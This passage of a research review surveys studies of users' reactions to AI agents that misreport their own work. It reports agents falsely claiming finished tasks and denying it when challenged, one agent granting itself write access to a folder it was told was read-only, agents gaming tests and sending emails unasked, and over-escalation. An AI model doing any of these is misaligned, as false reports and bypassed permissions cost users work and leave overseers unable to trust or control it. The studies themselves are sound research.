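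Even with the conversation available, "cannot determine" made up 48.17% of the causes that the language model assigned to inaccurate reports. The other options included acting too early, losing track of earlier context and failing to follow instructions, but none was an intention to deceive. The study therefore doesn't measure how many of these reports were dishonest, or how many developers thought they were.

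Tang and colleagues report that 90.50% of all episodes imposed only "effort / trust cost", their label for episodes in which the developer had to correct or reassess something but the software and its surroundings suffered no damage. They didn't measure trust. An episode in which a developer repeats an instruction falls into this category even if her trust hasn't changed, while one in which she stops using the agent after it breaks a build is excluded because the build was damaged. The language model's severity ratings also matched those of human experts in only 64% of the episodes the experts checked.

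A developer who objects may still rely on the agent and expect it to fix the problem. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent put things right after an objection in 91.49%, while the developer took over the work in 5.52%. Taking over is the closest of these outcomes to no longer relying on the agent, but it was most common after agents had done more than the developer asked, not after false reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that undoing the extra work is easier than explaining in a prompt what to remove. The 5.52% excludes developers who took over without saying so or stopped using the agent.

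When a session contained a breakdown, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Inaccurate reports, like every other kind of breakdown, were more likely than chance to recur in the following session. This could simply be because the same agent kept struggling with the same difficult code, or because some developers complain more than others.

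Distrust could also contribute to the pattern. A developer who has caught one false report may check the next one more carefully and find more to object to, even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The study includes only breakdowns that developers noticed and mentioned, so it can't distinguish a less reliable agent from a warier user. An outside check of every report, like the one Yang and colleagues made for their random sample, could distinguish them. If objections rose after the first discovery while the actual rate of false reports stayed level, that would suggest users had become more vigilant.

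Inaccurate self-reporting also made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of breakdowns per user message fell during the same period, so the growing share doesn't mean agents misreported their work more often. In a hypothetical example, if developers made 100 complaints one month, 20 of them about false reports, and 60 complaints a year later, 15 of them about false reports, the share would rise from 20% to 25% even though the number fell.

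Part of the rise may also reflect a change in how people use agents. Command-line sessions became a larger part of the collection over time, and inaccurate reports account for 26.66% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20.36% in code editors. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks on the command line and work more closely with the agent in code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share of inaccurate reports still rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

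## How experienced users rate different agent failures

The coding logs record what developers typed after they caught a false report, but not whether they would give the agent similar work again. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues asked 73 frequent users of agents that question, after sorting users' complaints into 23 types of failure. The types include reporting work the agent didn't do and stopping before the work is finished, so the ratings allow a rough comparison between false success claims and failures that an agent may have admitted.

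### Complaints collected from Reddit

The complaints are 6,623 descriptions of failures that the researchers found in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents between January 2025 and June 2026. "Execution misrepresentation", where the agent gives a false account of its own actions, made up 10.3% of these. "Premature termination", where the agent abandons, hands back or postpones unfinished work, made up 4.5%. In one post, which closely resembles the 15-file example, the user discovered later that the agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported otherwise. People can only post about failures they notice, so false reports may be more common than these shares suggest.

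The survey ran in July and August 2026. About 45% of participants were software engineers and 32% were researchers. Each participant rated five types of failure. For each type, they read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words based on real posts. Those who had experienced the failure then rated their own most recent case, while the others imagined how they would react. They used five-point scales to rate how serious the failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks in future.

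Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. How often participants recalled a type of failure was unrelated to how many later said they had experienced it. For example, 81% of those asked had encountered an agent that was too flattering or apologetic, but nobody had mentioned one unprompted.

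### False reports and early stops

| Type of failure | What the agent does | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Security circumvention | Bypasses a safety or security control | 4.24 |
| Exposure of information | Reveals data to people who shouldn't see it | 4.14 |
| Execution misrepresentation | Misreports its own actions | Above the average of about 3.1 |
| Premature termination | Stops before the task is complete | 2.35 |
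| Over-escalation | Asks for permission it doesn't need | 1.93 |
| Tooling misrepresentation | Misstates which tools it has | 1.83 |

In the published estimates, security circumvention scored 1.18 points higher than the other failure types, which implies that the others averaged about 3.1. Mittal and colleagues place execution misrepresentation among the failures that are both severe and hard to notice, which puts it at least 0.7 points above premature termination.

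That gap fits the hypothesis, but the researchers compared each type with all the others combined, not these two with each other. They found security circumvention and exposure of information to be reliably more severe than the rest, and the bottom three types in the table to be reliably less severe. Execution misrepresentation is in neither group. The survey therefore gives better evidence that users are lenient about early stops than that they are especially harsh about false reports.

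The evidence on willingness to delegate is weaker still. Mittal and colleagues name only security circumvention as a reliable deterrent, with an average rating of 2.14, compared with about 3.0 for the other types. But only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the study would probably have missed an effect of false reports half as large as that of security circumvention.

Premature termination is also an imperfect stand-in for admitted failure, because an agent that hands back unfinished work may either say so or claim the work is finished. In one scenario, an agent converting a website into a mobile app announces "migration completed", and the user then finds that core features are missing. This is a false success claim that the user discovers, but it belongs to the category that participants rated as mild. If people do mind false claims, participants would have rated a category containing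 only admissions as even milder, and the gap would be wider.

The scenarios also differ in how much work the agent did. The migration agent opened pull requests and built parts of the app. In a scenario for execution misrepresentation, GitHub's Copilot claims to have created one document and edited three others, but the new document is empty and the other three are unchanged. When the user objects, the agent insists it made the edits. The user redoes everything by hand and then rechecks every other success message from that session. A participant who found this worse than the unfinished app could have been reacting to the false report, the denial, the missing work or the extra checking.

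False success claims also appear in failure types other than execution misrepresentation. In a scenario for "reference misrepresentation", an agent tells the user that the program runs a validation step and cites a line of code that is only a comment. In a scenario for "self-evaluation bias", an agent reviews its own code very favorably even though a required feature is missing. So comparing execution misrepresentation with the other types partly means comparing some false success claims with others.

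False reports are hard to spot, and participants tended to rate hidden failures as more severe, which may explain part of the gap. To separate this effect from that of the false statement itself, a study would need to have participants rate one scenario in the same three versions as the 15-file example.

### False statements that users forgive

Tooling misrepresentation, where an agent denies having a tool it has or claims one it doesn't, had the lowest severity rating of the types in the table. This shows that people don't judge every false statement by a machine harshly. In one scenario, an assistant says it can't create calendar events, although it did so the week before, and then creates the event a few messages later.

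An agent that understates its abilities wastes a little of the user's time but gives her no reason to skip a check. It also gets no credit for work it hasn't done, so she has less reason to suspect deceit. But users may rate this failure as mild simply because it does little damage.

Participants were similarly lenient about over-escalation. In that scenario, the user has already told an agent to go ahead but spends most of the session clicking through its requests for confirmation. If people consider even this a minor fault, they probably won't mind much when an agent occasionally mentions a doubt that turns out to be unfounded.

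Security circumvention looks more like an integrity violation. In one scenario, the user tells an agent that a folder is read-only. The agent replies "ok", gives itself permission to write there and overwrites a file. Exposure of information was about as severe, but its scenario describes what looks like an accident: a stranger's address appears in the text of a scanned contract. The researchers don't name exposure as a reliable deterrent to delegating. People may be more willing to forgive a serious accident than the breaking of a rule the agent had accepted. With so few raters, though, the difference between the two types might be due to chance.

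### Milder ratings after first-hand experience

Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure. They rated it 0.60 points less severe than people who hadn't experienced it but thought it plausible, and 0.84 points less severe than people who thought it wouldn't happen in their work. They were also more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 and 0.98 points respectively.

Mittal and colleagues relate this to research on risky choices showing that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. Someone who has already recovered from a false report knows that recovery is possible and roughly how long it takes.

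Selection could produce the same pattern. The researchers recruited frequent users, so anyone who gave up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. People who are comfortable delegating also delegate more, so they encounter more failures. The two groups also rated different events. The experienced users judged their own most recent case, which may have been less dramatic than the scenario.

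First-hand experience also makes the failure types harder to compare. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had experienced it, so its high score comes almost entirely from people imagining the failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the people who rated premature termination had experienced it, but only 40% of those who rated execution misrepresentation had. If experience lowers a rating by about 0.7 points, that difference alone would make execution misrepresentation look about 0.3 points worse than premature termination.

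### Carrying on after broken assurances

Interviews with people who use chatbots every day suggest another reason a false report may not drive users away. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025, using video diaries, home and office visits, and follow-up calls. They define agency as a person's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Among participants who felt that AI had increased their agency, even serious errors did little to change how much they used it.

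Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation. It falsely told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She told the chatbot she couldn't deal with it just then, but she never considered giving it up. She credited AI with much larger benefits, including help in recognising spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult.

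Rhonda may have stopped believing the chatbot's progress reports while still valuing its advice, so her continued use doesn't show that she still trusted it. Beacock and colleagues argue that trust explains such behaviour poorly, because their participants were weighing the benefits of use against the harm an error might do. The interviews also don't show whether Rhonda thought the chatbot had lied or misjudged its own progress.

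Another participant, a medical student called Sal, discovered late in a conversation about investing that the chatbot had invented a key figure. He swore at it, then laughed the episode off. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he told the researchers. He had little trust to lose, like the developer in the earlier Bayes example who already expected many false reports.

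All the main participants were daily users when the research began, so the study could not include people who had already quit after a failure. Some participants felt no gain in agency, but the researchers don't test the explanation by comparing these participants' reactions to errors with everyone else's. Google funded the work and employs several of the researchers. The interviews took place before agents were widespread, and a chatbot's wrong answer is usually easier to discard than an agent's unfinished changes to a program.

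Some users do withdraw, at least from a particular product. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people with agentic AI companions, describes a participant who lost patience after repeated difficulties and began talking less to Claude and more to GPT. Teddy, a salesman in the study by Beacock and colleagues, switched to DeepSeek when ChatGPT got stuck. Both still relied on AI, so the change would not have shown up in a survey about AI in general.

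### Regret over a successful task

Users can also wish an agent hadn't acted without their approval, even when they think it did a competent job. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The 20 students in their study trusted an agent least when it emailed a professor, and all 20 mentioned that it had sent the message without asking. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 out of 5 for this task, compared with no more than 2.85 for any other.

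The agent may not have exceeded its authority, since the task was to draft and send the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but still thought it should have let a person review the text first. The students had also been asked to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints. They rated the email task as less successful than the others (3.70, against at least 4.30), so disappointment with the result may explain some of the lost trust.

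Another task is more relevant to honest reporting. The agent produced a useful two-day schedule, but it also saved a file in the student's folder without warning. Eight of the 20 students were surprised by this, and one complained that the agent "failed to mention" the file. This is the reverse of a silent failure, because the agent didn't report something it had done. The students' trust on this task still averaged 3.85, about the same as on the tasks without such a surprise, so leaving out a harmless extra seems to have had little effect on their trust.

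None of the students ruled out using the agent again, although nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. Fifteen wanted better previews of its actions, but the students' wish to verify results by hand did not differ reliably between the email task and the others. An agent that acts without permission seems to make people want to control its next action, and checking a finished result doesn't let them do that.

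### Checking the work instead of withdrawing it

Mittal and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked participants what they would change in the longer term. The most common answer was rewriting the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the changes described by people who had experienced a failure. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it had overstepped its authority, but to check its work by hand after misrepresentation or after it had gamed a test or target. The researchers take this as a sign that these failures affect trust.

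One participant's agent worked outside the task. The participant called this failure only slightly serious and was still somewhat likely to delegate similar work. Despite these mild ratings, the participant had thrown away the agent's changes, redone the fix by hand and begun reading every change before accepting it "rather than trusting the agent's summary". By Mayer and colleagues' standard, the participant was no longer taking the risk of trusting the agent.

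An example with invented figures shows why people might respond this way. Suppose a job takes a developer 180 minutes by hand or 20 minutes to delegate. Checking the result takes another 60 minutes. If the agent's report is false, putting things right takes 30 minutes when she catches the problem at once, and 480 minutes when she finds it a week later. For a share *p* of false reports, her average time is

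accepting the report: 20 + 480*p*

checking the work: 80 + 30*p*.

Checking saves time once *p* exceeds about 13%. In the earlier Bayes example, the developer expected about 10% of reports to be false before she caught one and 29% afterwards. At 10%, accepting takes 68 minutes on average and checking takes 83. At 29%, accepting takes 159 minutes and checking takes 89. She should start checking, but she shouldn't take the job back, because delegating and checking would take only 110 minutes even if every report were false. If surveyed, she would still say she would delegate again, although each job now takes her about 20 minutes longer.

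This result depends on checking being much quicker than doing the work. If checking took nearly as long, the user would have to choose between trusting the report and doing the work by hand, and would choose the latter once she expected more than a third of reports to be false. This matters most for people who find code hard to review. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing what agents produce. These developers would lose the most by giving up agents, but they are also the least able to catch false reports by checking.

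Many developers use coding agents without fully trusting them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those didn't trust the output. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that agents now rank among developers' main tools for writing and testing code, but that developers still check code manually to decide what reaches production. Neither finding shows that agents' false success claims led developers to check the code, since companies also require reviews of code that people write.

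When an agent writes both a program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, so passing tests are not independent evidence that the program is right. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues more broadly that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise an agent. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents' interfaces should show evidence of finished work, such as screenshots or a short replay, so that users don't have to choose between the agent's own report and a long log of its actions.
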